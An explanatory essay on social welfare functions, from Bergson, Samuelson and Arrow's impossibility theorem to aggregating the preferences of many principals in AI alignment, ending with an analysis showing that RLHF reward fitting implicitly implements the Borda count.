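# Social welfare functions and AI systems that serve many people

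## What is a social welfare function, and did Arrow prove it impossible?

A social welfare function is a mathematical function that scores each possible state of society by how well off its people are, with higher scores for better states. Economists use these functions to express a view about when one person's gain makes up for another's loss. The idea comes from welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges how good outcomes and policies are. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what people want, have since adopted it for systems whose users disagree.

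In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published an impossibility theorem. The theorem is correct, but it rules out a good deal less than much of the profession came to believe, which was that no social welfare function could be acceptable.

### Separating efficiency from distribution

Abram Burk introduced the social welfare function in *A Reformulation of Certain Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1938). He later changed his surname to Bergson. Paul Samuelson made the idea famous in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), and economists now call it the Bergson–Samuelson social welfare function.

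Before Bergson, the Cambridge economists Alfred Marshall and A. C. Pigou treated the welfare of a community as the sum of its members' satisfactions. By the 1930s many economists doubted that anyone could compare one person's satisfaction with another's, so they adopted a weaker standard, named after Vilfredo Pareto. An option is Pareto-optimal when no alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off.

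Pareto optimality usually leaves far too many options. If several people want a cake, every division that uses the whole cake is Pareto-optimal, including the one that gives it all to one person. Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) gives the example of abolishing a tax on some good, which could leave everybody better off if combined with a suitable redistribution of income. Many redistributions would do this, and a government has to pick one before it can act, but Pareto optimality doesn't help it choose.

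Bergson's function fills the gap. Write u₁(x) for the utility of person 1 in state x, a number that is higher the better that person likes x, and so on up to uₙ(x). The score of state x is then

W(u₁(x), …, uₙ(x)),

where W rises whenever somebody's utility rises and nobody's falls. Any W of this kind reaches its maximum at a Pareto-optimal state, whatever view of fair distribution has gone into its shape. So Bergson could derive the efficiency conditions of economics once, for everybody, and leave the quarrel about distribution to the choice of W. Schools of thought that disagreed about the ideal distribution turned out to share most of these conditions, according to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*. Samuelson, in *Abram Bergson* (2004), a memoir of his friend, put the point the other way round: the Pareto conditions are necessary for fairness between persons but not sufficient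 for it.

### Sum, product and minimum

Three shapes of W come up again and again. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of utilities, Nash welfare is their product, and maximin welfare is the utility of the worst-off person. They look unrelated, but for positive utilities a single formula joins them:

W = Σ uᵢ^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ), with ρ ≥ 0.

The parameter ρ sets how much extra weight the formula gives to people who are badly off. A small gain to someone at utility u is weighted in proportion to u^(−ρ), so a gain to a person at utility 1 counts four times as much as the same gain to a person at utility 4 when ρ = 1, and sixteen times as much when ρ = 2. At ρ = 0, everyone's gains count equally and the formula is the sum of utilities. As ρ approaches 1, the formula ranks states by the sum of the logarithms of utilities, which gives the same ranking as their product. As ρ goes to infinity, it ranks states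 by the lowest utility.

Take three people, Ana, Ben and Cleo, and two options. Option A gives them utilities of (9, 4, 1) and option B gives them (5, 4, 4). Ana prefers A, Cleo prefers B, and Ben is indifferent. A has the larger sum, 14 to 13, but B has the larger product, 80 to 36, and the larger minimum, 4 to 1. As ρ rises from 0 (the sum) to 1 (the product), the choice switches from A to B at about 0.26, so even a mild concern for the badly off is enough to choose B here.

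This choice may not be purely ethical, because different utility numbers can describe the same ranking. If someone divides all of Ana's utilities by ten, or subtracts 4 from each, she still prefers A to B, and the new numbers describe her ranking exactly as well as the old ones.

| Utilities | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (9, 4, 1), B (5, 4, 4) | A, 14 to 13 | B, 80 to 36 | B, 4 to 1 |
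| Ana's divided by ten: A (0.9, 4, 1), B (0.5, 4, 4) | B, 8.5 to 5.9 | B, 8 to 3.6 | A, 0.9 to 0.5 |
| Ana's lowered by 4: A (5, 4, 1), B (1, 4, 4) | A, 10 to 9 | A, 20 to 16 | tie, 1 to 1 |

Dividing by ten reverses the results under both the sum and the minimum, in opposite directions. So the original results depended on more than the three rankings. They also required an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that one person gains more than another or is better off.

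The sum, the minimum and the product require different comparisons between people. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) gives the standard account, which classifies them by which changes to people's numbers leave the verdict the same. The sum requires comparable differences, so each person's numbers can be shifted up or down separately, but everyone's must be stretched by the same factor. The minimum requires comparable levels, so the numbers can be stretched, even unevenly, as long as everyone's are stretched in the same way. With the product, each person's numbers can be stretched by a different factor, which is why the second row of the table leaves the verdict at B, but a shift can change the verdict, as the third row shows. The product therefore needs a meaningful zero for each person, such as how that person would fare if the group reached no agreement. This is a weaker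 requirement than a common unit, but someone still has to set the zero.

Many economists of Arrow's generation thought none of this information was available. Arrow wrote in 1951 that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes this passage and traces it to the neoclassical economics of the time. If the information is unavailable, a social welfare function can use only people's rankings.

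### Arrow's theorem

Can a group get from its members' rankings to a ranking of its own? Majority voting is the natural thing to try. Arrow began with the old paradox that defeats it. Three voters face disarmament (A), cold war (B) and hot war (C):

- Voter 1 ranks A over B over C.
- Voter 2 ranks B over C over A.
- Voter 3 ranks C over A over B.

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, and voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C. The group should therefore prefer A to C, but voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle, and it leaves the group with no best option even though each voter's preferences are consistent. Arrow thought recent votes in Congress had followed the same pattern, with three options: no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

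Arrow's question was whether some cleverer procedure could avoid this. Call the list of everyone's rankings a preference profile, and call any procedure that turns profiles into a collective ranking or choice an aggregation rule. (Arrow called his version a "social welfare function" too, which has not helped.) In the form that became standard after the 1963 edition of his book, he asked four things of a rule:

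- It yields a complete and consistent collective ranking for every possible profile.
- If everybody prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y. This is the weak Pareto condition.
- The collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

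No rule satisfies all four conditions when there are at least three options and at least two people. The 1950 article used two other conditions in place of weak Pareto. One was that an option never falls in the collective ranking because people have come to like it more. The other was that no collective preference is fixed in advance. Arrow derived weak Pareto from these two conditions and independence.

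Arrow's proof for two people and three options is short. Suppose that in some case the group ranks x above y when person 1 does and person 2 ranks y above x. By independence, it must do so whenever they disagree in this way. Now let person 1 rank x over y over z, and person 2 rank y over z over x. The group ranks x above y, as just shown, and y above z, because both people do, so it must rank x above z. Only person 1 ranks x above z, so by independence person 1 prevails whenever they disagree in this way about x and z. Repeating the step with other rankings shows that person 1 prevails on every pair and is therefore a dictator.

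To avoid that, the group has to declare a tie whenever the two disagree. But suppose person 1 ranks x over y over z, and person 2 ranks z over x over y. Both prefer x to y, so the group does too. They disagree on y and z, so those tie, which puts x above z. They also disagree on x and z, so those must tie, which contradicts that ranking.

Arrow's result depends most heavily on independence, which is also the condition most open to doubt. Arrow defended it with the example of an election. If a candidate dies after the ballots are in, officials should be able to strike out the name without changing how the surviving candidates compare. Some sensible rules don't allow this. Under the Borda count, a candidate scores a point for every rival that a voter ranks below them. In Arrow's example, two voters rank four candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x beats z by 7 points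 to 5. If y, whom all three voters rank below x, is struck out, x and z tie at 4 points each. Arrow found this unacceptable. One could equally say that y's position gave information about how strongly the voters felt.

Arrow took his theorem to show that, without interpersonal comparisons of utility, every otherwise satisfactory rule is either dictatorial or imposed in advance. As Baccelli recounts, Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even if utilities measure how strongly each person feels, as long as they can't be compared between people. If they can be compared, the impossibility goes away, because ranking options by the sum of people's utilities or by the lowest utility satisfies independence, weak Pareto and non-dictatorship.

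### Does the theorem apply to Bergson and Samuelson?

Arrow thought his theorem applied to Bergson's social welfare function. He argued that Bergson's function has the same mathematical form as his own, because both take people's tastes and return a ranking of social states. He concluded that "we cannot construct a Bergson social welfare function" that meets his conditions for every set of tastes.

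Samuelson replied that Arrow was addressing a different problem. A Bergson–Samuelson function ranks states for one society, given its members' actual preferences. With three people and three options, there are 13 possible rankings for each person, counting ties, and so 2,197 possible profiles. Arrow's rule must produce a social ranking for every profile, while a Bergson–Samuelson function needs to handle only one. In Samuelson's words, "It could be any one, but it is only one." For the three voters in the majority cycle, an ethical observer may judge all three options equally good, or rank A over C over B, which is no voter's own ranking. Neither judgment violates the Pareto condition, because the voters don't all agree on any pair. Independence doesn't rule out either judgment, because it only restricts how the social ranking for one profile relates to the ranking for another.

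In 1976 Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and independently Robert Parks, tried to close this escape by proving impossibility theorems for a single fixed profile. They replaced independence with neutrality, which says that if each person ranks x against y the same way they rank z against w, society must too. If the profile is varied enough to contain every pattern of preference over three options, neutrality and weak Pareto together imply a dictator. Parks concluded that a Bergson function must either compare utilities between people or be dictatorial.

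Suppose there are two people, and compare a starting state with all the states in which person 1 is better off and person 2 is worse off. The pattern of preferences is the same in each comparison, so neutrality requires society to rank all of these states the same way against the starting state. They cannot all tie with it, because some of them are better than others for both people. If society prefers any of them to the starting state, it must prefer all of them, however small person 1's gain and however large person 2's loss.

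Samuelson thought this exposed the problem, and in 1977 he replied with an example in which person 1 has 100 chocolates and person 2 has none. Most people would approve of moving one chocolate to person 2, or fifty. Under neutrality, anyone who approves of that must also approve of moving all 100, because in each case person 1 objects and person 2 is pleased. Few moral views, egalitarian or otherwise, are compatible with such a condition.

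### Who was right?

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, reviewed the whole exchange and agreed with Samuelson's conclusion, but criticized much of the reasoning on both sides.

They regard the argument about one profile versus many as a distraction. If Samuelson's single profile "could be any one", then there is a Bergson–Samuelson ranking for each possible profile, and together these rankings make up a rule defined on all profiles. Sen and Arrow both rightly made this point against him. Samuelson should have disputed whether the rankings for different profiles must be consistent with one another in the way that independence requires. Instead he kept calling Arrow's conditions plausible while rejecting neutrality. This was awkward because the step in Arrow's proof that extends one person's power from one pair of alternatives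 to others is itself a claim of neutrality.

The social choice theorists needed to show either that Bergson and Samuelson were already committed to neutrality or that everyone should accept it. Fleurbaey and Mongin argue that the theorists showed neither.

Bergson and Samuelson accepted the Pareto principle and ordinalism, the view that only people's rankings matter and the utility numbers are mere labels. Parks took ordinalism to mean that a fixed W must produce the same social decisions however each person's utilities are rescaled, and neutrality does follow from that. But Samuelson had written in 1947 that if the utility numbers change, the form of W changes with them so that every social decision stays the same. In the example above, if an observer favours A by the plain sum and Ana's numbers are then divided by ten, the observer will switch to 10u₁ + u₂ + u₃ and still favour A. The table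 shows reversals only because it holds W fixed.

Kemp and Ng called their conditions reasonable in 1976. But in 1977, after Samuelson's chocolate example, they said they made no claim about whether the conditions were reasonable, and that neutrality merely expressed ordinalism. They had promised to prove this last point, but their 1982 proof relied on a further independence premise, which they defended as "extremely reasonable".

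Not everyone ought to accept neutrality, either. Robert Pollak, who gave the single-profile theorem its cleanest form, observed that under neutrality, if a group of jurors can elect a foreman over the opposition of the rest, it can also convict a defendant over their opposition. D. J. Mayston raised a deeper problem. Suppose person 1 ranks x, z, w, y from best to worst, person 2 ranks w, y, x, z, and society ranks x and y equal. Both people prefer w to y and x to z, so society must rank w above z. But person 1 prefers x to y and z to w, while person 2 has the opposite preference in both cases. Since society ranks x and y equal, neutrality requires it to rank z and w equal too. Mayston argued that the conflict arises because rankings contain more information than pairwise comparisons reveal. Here, z and w lie between x and y for person 1 but outside them for person 2, and a rule can use that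 information without measuring utility.

All this matters more because a decent function can be built from rankings alone. Samuelson took thirty years to offer one, and it was only a sketch. Fleurbaey and Mongin supply a worked version, which draws on Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler's work on fair division. Suppose Dora and Emil are to share 10 loaves and 10 bottles of wine. Dora gets 6 loaves and 2 bottles, and likes this exactly as much as 4 of each, which is 40% of the total. Emil gets 4 loaves and 8 bottles, and likes this as much as 7 of each, or 70%. The allocation's score is the lower figure, 40%. Relabelling anybody's utilities doesn't change the score, because the percentages depend only on what Dora and Emil find equally good. The function has no dictator, and swapping the two people's names doesn't change the score either.

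The function does violate independence, because it scores an allocation using how Dora and Emil feel about equal shares of the whole stock, which may not be on offer. Arrow argued against using such preferences. Suppose everyone agrees on a division in which wine-lovers get more wine and less bread, and then all the wine is destroyed. Arrow felt that a taste nobody could now satisfy gave wine-lovers no claim to extra bread. That seems fair, but as Fleurbaey and Mongin reply, it hardly follows that a comparison of two divisions of bread and wine must ignore how people feel about every other division.

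Arrow himself called his independence condition "stricter than desirable" in 1967, and by 1983 he had accepted that non-dictatorial Bergson–Samuelson functions exist without difficulty. Other economists were slower to recognise that his theorem did not disprove Bergson's function, and Samuelson guessed that this confusion had kept Bergson from winning a Nobel prize.

Arrow's theorem still applies to any rule that handles every profile and uses only pairwise rankings. Such a rule will produce cycles, have a dictator or violate unanimity, however the voting system is designed. Welfare economics avoids this result because it never had to accept those conditions, but that leaves it with a function that has almost no content. Samuelson said that any ethical opinion was admissible as a choice of W, and Fleurbaey and Mongin say this made the function useless for deciding policy until somebody specified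 its shape.

Most social choice theorists now hold that there are two ways out of Arrow's theorem, comparing utilities or relaxing independence, and that neither is better justified than the other. Baccelli thinks the two are less different than this suggests, since relaxing independence also allows interpersonal comparisons of some kind. The bread-and-wine function seems to support this. It compares Dora's 40% with Emil's 70% and ranks Dora's claim as stronger. It uses no utility figures, but specifying it still required a comparison between people, because someone had to decide that a share of the total stock was the right measure for both of them.

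## What should an AI with many principals maximise?

A developer who wants to build a welfare function into an AI system must first decide whose welfare to include. Economists call the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts its principal. Much writing on alignment refers to "our" goals without specifying whether the principal is the customer who operates the system or everyone it affects. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effects on third parties, from social alignment, in which it pursues society's goals and takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

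In one of their examples, Ted builds a system to screen résumés and leaves race out of the training data to avoid racial bias. The system still infers race from names, addresses and schools, and reproduces the bias of past hiring. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted did not get what he wanted. In another example, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and it makes political polarisation much worse. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the model too narrow a goal. If he finds out and changes nothing, the failure is one of social alignment. Better tools for giving Mark what he wants would therefore help only if he objects to the polarisation.

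Polarisation here is an externality, an effect on people who neither agreed to it nor are compensated for it. Korinek and Balwit also count surveillance, manipulative selling and automation that pushes down wages as externalities. They would accept some externalities, since a system that creates a great deal of value may be worth having even if it displaces some jobs. Judging whether it is requires weighing the gains against the losses, and a welfare function provides a way to do that.

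They call the limiting case ideal social alignment. It assumes that society has complete preferences over every choice the system might face, and that society itself builds, operates and fully controls the system. Society is then the operator, so social alignment is direct alignment with a larger principal. A perfectly altruistic operator could achieve the same result, but one who misread society's preferences, or failed to notice them changing, would in effect be a dictator.

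Korinek and Balwit offer maximising a social welfare function as a benchmark rather than a design to implement, mainly because society has no complete set of preferences to give an AI. They rely on Arrow's theorem for this more than they need to, since the theorem does not rule out functions that compare people's utilities. The practical problem remains without the theorem, because people disagree about how to weigh one another's interests, and a well-meaning developer who installs the wrong function will still do harm.

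### Keeping to what people agree on

Korinek and Balwit's fallback is a partial ordering, a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. Society may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. An AI system is then socially aligned if it never makes a choice that contradicts the agreed rankings. They see human rights as a partial ordering, because rights settle certain choices and leave the rest open.

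Requiring unanimity would settle very little, so they allow near-universal agreement to count. This has a drawback that they don't discuss. Suppose ten people rank ten options, and each person's ranking is the previous person's with the top option moved to the bottom. Nine out of ten people then prefer the first option to the second, the second to the third, and so on up to the tenth, but nine out of ten also prefer the tenth to the first. A 90% standard can therefore produce the same kind of cycle as majority voting, though it takes more options and a less likely pattern of opinion.

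The partial ordering also covers fewer choices as the group grows. A company's workers, shareholders and suppliers may agree that its AI should win customers from a rival. The nation has no such preference, but it agrees that both firms should obey the law, and it leaves them free to compete. For humanity as a whole, Korinek and Balwit suggest a short list of shared preferences, which includes avoiding extinction and keeping humans involved in the gravest decisions of autonomous weapons. Where people disagree, they sometimes still want operators to be free to choose. When they don't, Korinek and Balwit leave the conflict to governance. That is reasonable, but it means the partial ordering is least helpful for heavily disputed externalities.

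### Can the sum of utilities make everyone worse off?

In a footnote, Korinek and Balwit add that even maximising the sum of everyone's utilities may lead to Pareto-dominated outcomes, in which somebody could gain without anybody losing. This cannot happen with a fixed set of people and known outcomes, because any such gain would raise the sum.

The footnote cites Eckersley (2019), *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, which contains no such result. The paper reports theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. According to one, any complete ranking of populations must imply at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. One of the six is that a population can be better than another of the same size in which everybody is happier. Ranking by total utility avoids that conclusion but implies a different one, the Repugnant Conclusion: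 for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better.

The footnote is closest to being true in cases like the following. Suppose ten people have a utility of 100 each, and a policy would reduce each of them to 1 while bringing a thousand more people into existence, also at 1. The total rises from 1,000 to 1,010, but all ten of the original people are worse off. Even so, one can call the result Pareto-dominated only by ignoring the thousand people who would not otherwise exist.

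Eckersley does give a separate argument for partial orderings. Each theorem constructs a cycle of populations in which a strong moral intuition supports every step. At least two steps must be left undecided to break the cycle, because if only one is, the others still imply an answer to it. A system could instead assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every such ranking violates at least one step, so in a cycle of n steps, some step has a probability of at least 1/n of being violated. Eckersley concludes that high-stakes systems should sometimes be unsure what is best. He lists what they might do in those cases, including doing nothing, asking a supervisor or choosing at random, but admits that none of these options is ideal.

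### Harsanyi's theorem

For a fixed group, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 gives a positive reason to add utilities. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe it as the usual technical argument for aggregating preferences in AI. Suppose that each person chooses between gambles consistently enough for an expected utility to represent the choices, that the AI system does too, and that the system prefers one gamble to another whenever everybody does. Suppose also that everyone agrees on the probabilities. The system's utility function must then be

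U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

where the weights are the same for every outcome x.

A graph for two people shows why. Each point is a policy, meaning a complete plan for what the system will do in each situation, and each axis measures one person's expected utility. Because the system can also choose between policies at random, the points fill a region with no dents. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the region's upper right edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the two people's relative weights.

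The theorem leaves the weights open. Suppose two people each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. The weighted sum is highest for an even split as long as neither person's weight is more than twice the other's. Beyond that, it is highest when the person with the larger weight gets the whole cake. The even split and the two divisions that give one person everything are all Pareto-optimal, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one. Equal weights aren't neutral, because the result still depends on how each person's utilities are scaled, as it did with Ana's.

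Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining someone who didn't know which member of society they would be and thought each equally likely. He concluded that this person would want the highest average utility. John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment to argue for maximin. Manski (2025), an economist, reviews how his profession specifies welfare in *What is the General Welfare?* and doubts that either argument shows what a real society would accept.

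### Betting on a cake

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) ask what happens to Harsanyi's theorem when the principals disagree about facts. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them, and both have the utilities just given. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

An even split gives Alice and Bob 20 each. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but a robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights won't carry it out. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot splits it if the weights are roughly equal and favours the same person if they are lopsided. Adding utilities can therefore leave everyone worse off by their own estimates,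 but in this case that happens because Alice and Bob disagree about the facts.

To carry out the bet, the robot has to change Alice's and Bob's weights when it sees the cake. The weights start at 1:1. Alice gave red a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, so if the cake is red, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, and the ratio becomes 9:1. The table gives the weighted sums, with the weights scaled to add up to 1.

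| Division | Weights 1:1 | Weights 9:1, after seeing red |
|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 15 | 3 |

Critch and Russell prove that this holds in general. If a policy is Pareto-optimal for two principals, there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that at every step it picks the action a that maximises

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o, a].

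Here o is everything the system has observed so far, P₁(o) is the probability of those observations under principal 1's original beliefs, given the system's past actions, and E₁ is an expectation under principal 1's beliefs. The system judges how well an action serves each person by that person's own beliefs, and it gives more weight to people whose beliefs have predicted events better. Conversely, any policy that follows this rule with positive starting weights is Pareto-optimal. If the principals share the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

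The proof treats the weights as probabilities, as if a biased coin decided whether Alice's world and utilities or Bob's were the real ones. A system that maximised expected utility without seeing the coin would follow Bayes' rule and shift weight towards whichever of them had predicted its observations better.

The shifts can become extreme. If Alice and Bob treat the cakes as independent and three red ones arrive in a row, the ratio reaches 729:1, and Bob has little reason left to honour the arrangement. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their result helps only if the principals remain willing to uphold a contract after its bets are settled. They mainly hope that rival nations might share one powerful system instead of racing to build two, and in that case it would be serious if the losing nation withdrew.

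### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that a system need not respect an agreement that exists only because the parties disagree about the facts. He imagines a poor, traditional country where everyone wants a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end the old way of life. The others love the old ways and expect only a little extra convenience, because they think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses. An international body would pay for the bridge if the people agreed, but Mongin thinks their unanimity gives the body no reason to build it. He argues that a bare preference is not a reason, and that the reasons behind these preferences conflict. Fleurbaey (2020), in *Philippe Mongin 1950–2020*, gives a starker example, in which two sides agree to go to war because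 each is confident of winning.

The cake bet fits Mongin's description. Alice and Bob disagree about the colour and about who should get the cake, and the two disagreements cancel out, so both prefer the bet. Whatever the colour, the bet gives one of them 30 and the other nothing, while a split gives each of them 20. Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler propose respecting a unanimous preference only if a single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. The bet fails this test because Alice should prefer it to a split only if the chance of red is above two-thirds, and Bob only if it is below one-third. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* keeps unanimity only for beliefs that society could consider reasonable, and derives a rule that averages people's beliefs and utilities separately. With equal weights, a robot following this rule would put the chance of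 red at 50% and split the cake.

Mongin recalls a theorem about a benevolent observer who holds one consistent set of beliefs and values and respects every unanimous preference. Such an observer must either adopt some individual's beliefs or values wholesale or cannot exist. Critch and Russell's robot respects unanimous preferences but lacks a single consistent set of beliefs and values, since its ranking of the divisions depends on a colour that nobody cares about. Mongin reports that most writers would rather give up the unanimity requirement.

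The right objective probably depends on what the system is for. If Alice and Bob are deciding whether to buy a robot together, the bet is theirs to make, and they may buy two separate robots if a shared one would refuse it. But their agreement is a much weaker guide to how well off they will be. The case for deferring to the principals weakens further when the bet also puts at risk people who never agreed to it, as when two nations share a weapon.

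### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to aggregating preferences even when everyone agrees on the facts, partly because the preferences people report may measure the wrong thing. Most users might say they would enjoy a language model that can write out copyrighted stories. Summing their answers could measure enjoyment well enough, but not whether the copying is fair to the rights holders. Similarly, if most of the people labelling harmful content don't notice a particular kind of bigotry, adding up their labels won't reveal it.

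They also doubt that anyone can put everybody's preferences on a common scale, or that a central planner could compute the best outcome even with such a scale. They see no developer with both the means and the incentive to build an impartially benevolent system. An attempt would concentrate enormous power, and they expect the creators' own values to prevail.

They instead want a contractualist approach, in which many AI systems each follow norms negotiated for their particular role by the people with a stake in them. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. An assistant would serve its user without harming others. Copyright holders might get a veto over copying, however many users would enjoy the stories. Self-interested parties can all gain from such terms, so this approach requires less goodwill than relying on a benevolent planner. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling,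 2025) makes a related criticism of aligning AI with human intentions, or with the aim of being helpful, honest and harmless. It argues that such standards give too little guidance when a system deals with many parties, and that they neglect the need to justify what the system does to the people it affects. Gabriel and Keeling want alignment to consist in treating people's claims fairly.

Parties may fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system can follow norms people would have agreed to, and that each party can run its own system where doing so barely affects outsiders. Neither reply helps much with the disputes that made social alignment hard in the first place, where one party's system seriously harms others and they disagree about what that party owes them. In those cases, the hope is that people will negotiate at least minimal safety standards.

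### How a welfarist can reply

A welfarist, who judges a state only by how well off people are in it, can reply that the problem in the copyright example is a badly chosen question. Manski points out that welfare economics doesn't require preferences to be selfish or to concern only consequences. People care about how income is distributed, whether the law treats equals equally and whether punishments fit crimes. He proposes measuring such preferences and including them in the welfare function. A user who would enjoy the stories but thinks the copying is wrong would then count as opposed if the principle mattered more to them than the stories.

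This answers the charge that welfare functions ignore fairness, but Manski accepts that it would also count the preferences of people who want more inequality or want a particular group to do badly. Kind preferences distort the total as well, because a patient with ten devoted relatives would count for more than an equally ill patient with none. Economists often leave out altruism and malice for this reason.

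Unlike a veto, a preference for respecting rights can also be outweighed. The welfarist can respond by choosing a function that protects individuals better than a sum does. Besides maximin, Manski suggests minimax regret, which picks the option where the furthest anyone falls short of their own best outcome is as small as possible. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have utilities of (9, 4, 1) under option A and (5, 4, 4) under option B. Cleo falls 3 short of her best under A, and Ana falls 4 short of hers under B, so minimax regret picks A, while maximin picks B. Neither rule depends on how many people are on each side, so if a population splits into two camps with opposed preferences, the choice is the same whether a camp has 1% of the people or 99%.

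Someone must still choose between these functions, and Manski's proposal doesn't provide a way to do so. One could survey people about how to combine preferences, but they would disagree about that too, and combining their answers would require another rule. Manski concedes that a planner would have to specify that rule.

Perhaps the better reply is to accept the norms and use welfare to judge them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves distinguish the procedure a system follows from the standard people use to evaluate it. Their objections about computation and concentrated power count much more against a machine that directly maximises everyone's welfare than against a legislature that compares two proposed copyright rules by asking how people would fare under each.

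Contracts don't remove the need to compare people, either. A party gets better terms from a negotiation if it would do well without one, so a firm that can deploy its system regardless will get better terms than the people it would harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want the bargaining to start from a fair position, or the terms to be ones that nobody could reasonably reject. The best-known bargaining rule, John Nash's, maximises Nash welfare with each person's zero set at what they would get without an agreement. Deciding whether that starting point is fair to the firm and to the people it would harm requires comparing how well off they would be there.

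## Which aggregation rule is hidden in training on human feedback?

Developers already combine the preferences of many people when they train a chatbot, usually without choosing a welfare function. They do it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes as the foundational technique of current alignment, in use at all the leading labs. RLHF has three steps:

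1. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. It gives each answer y a single number, r(y).
3. They train the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

The second step needs an assumption about how rewards relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator prefers y to z with probability

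P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

An answer with the same reward as its rival wins half the time, one that is ahead by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that is ahead by 3 wins 95%. Developers choose the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

This is sensible if the annotators are all judging the same quality and sometimes make mistakes. But if two-thirds of the choices favour y over z, the fitted reward gap between them is about 0.69, whether each annotator picks y two-thirds of the time or two-thirds of annotators always pick y and the rest always pick z. In the second case there is no noise to average away, and fitting the reward amounts to holding a vote.

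### Why the rule is Borda count

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue is the majority's first choice and beats each of the other colours by 3 votes to 2. Yet if annotators compare every pair equally often, red gets the highest fitted reward, at about 0.31, compared with 0 for blue and −1.24 for green.

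| Comparison | Share of people who agree | Share the reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The reward model is wrong about every pair, and for red against blue it predicts the wrong majority. But the errors cancel out for each colour. In both columns, red wins 70% of the time when averaged over its two rivals, blue wins 60% and green wins 20%.

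The averages have to match. Write σ for the Bradley–Terry function and P(y, z) for the share of people who prefer y to z, and suppose that each answer can have any reward at all. When the fit is as good as possible, a small change in r(y) makes no difference to it, and setting that derivative to zero gives

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y, z),

where both sums run over every rival z. The right-hand side is y's Borda count divided by the number of people. Now count each answer as tied with itself, which adds a half to both sides. The left-hand side becomes the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so a higher Borda count always means a higher reward. In the example the Borda counts are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green.

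The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains what it implies for RLHF. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and unrestricted rewards, so it describes the goal of reward learning more than the behavior of any particular reward model.

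The third step of RLHF then magnifies the outcome. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(βr(y)), where β is larger when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker. The odds of red against blue rise by a factor of 1.4 at β = 1 and about 21 at β = 10.

Borda count rewards answers that do reasonably well against most rivals. Halpern and colleagues see this as a preference for compromise, though critics have long complained that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the three people who like blue claimed to prefer green to red, the counts would be 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red, and blue would win.

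Training can also aggregate judgments made under different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half of the response pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness labels. Pooling the labels produced a figure of 25%, reflecting a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness that nobody had chosen.

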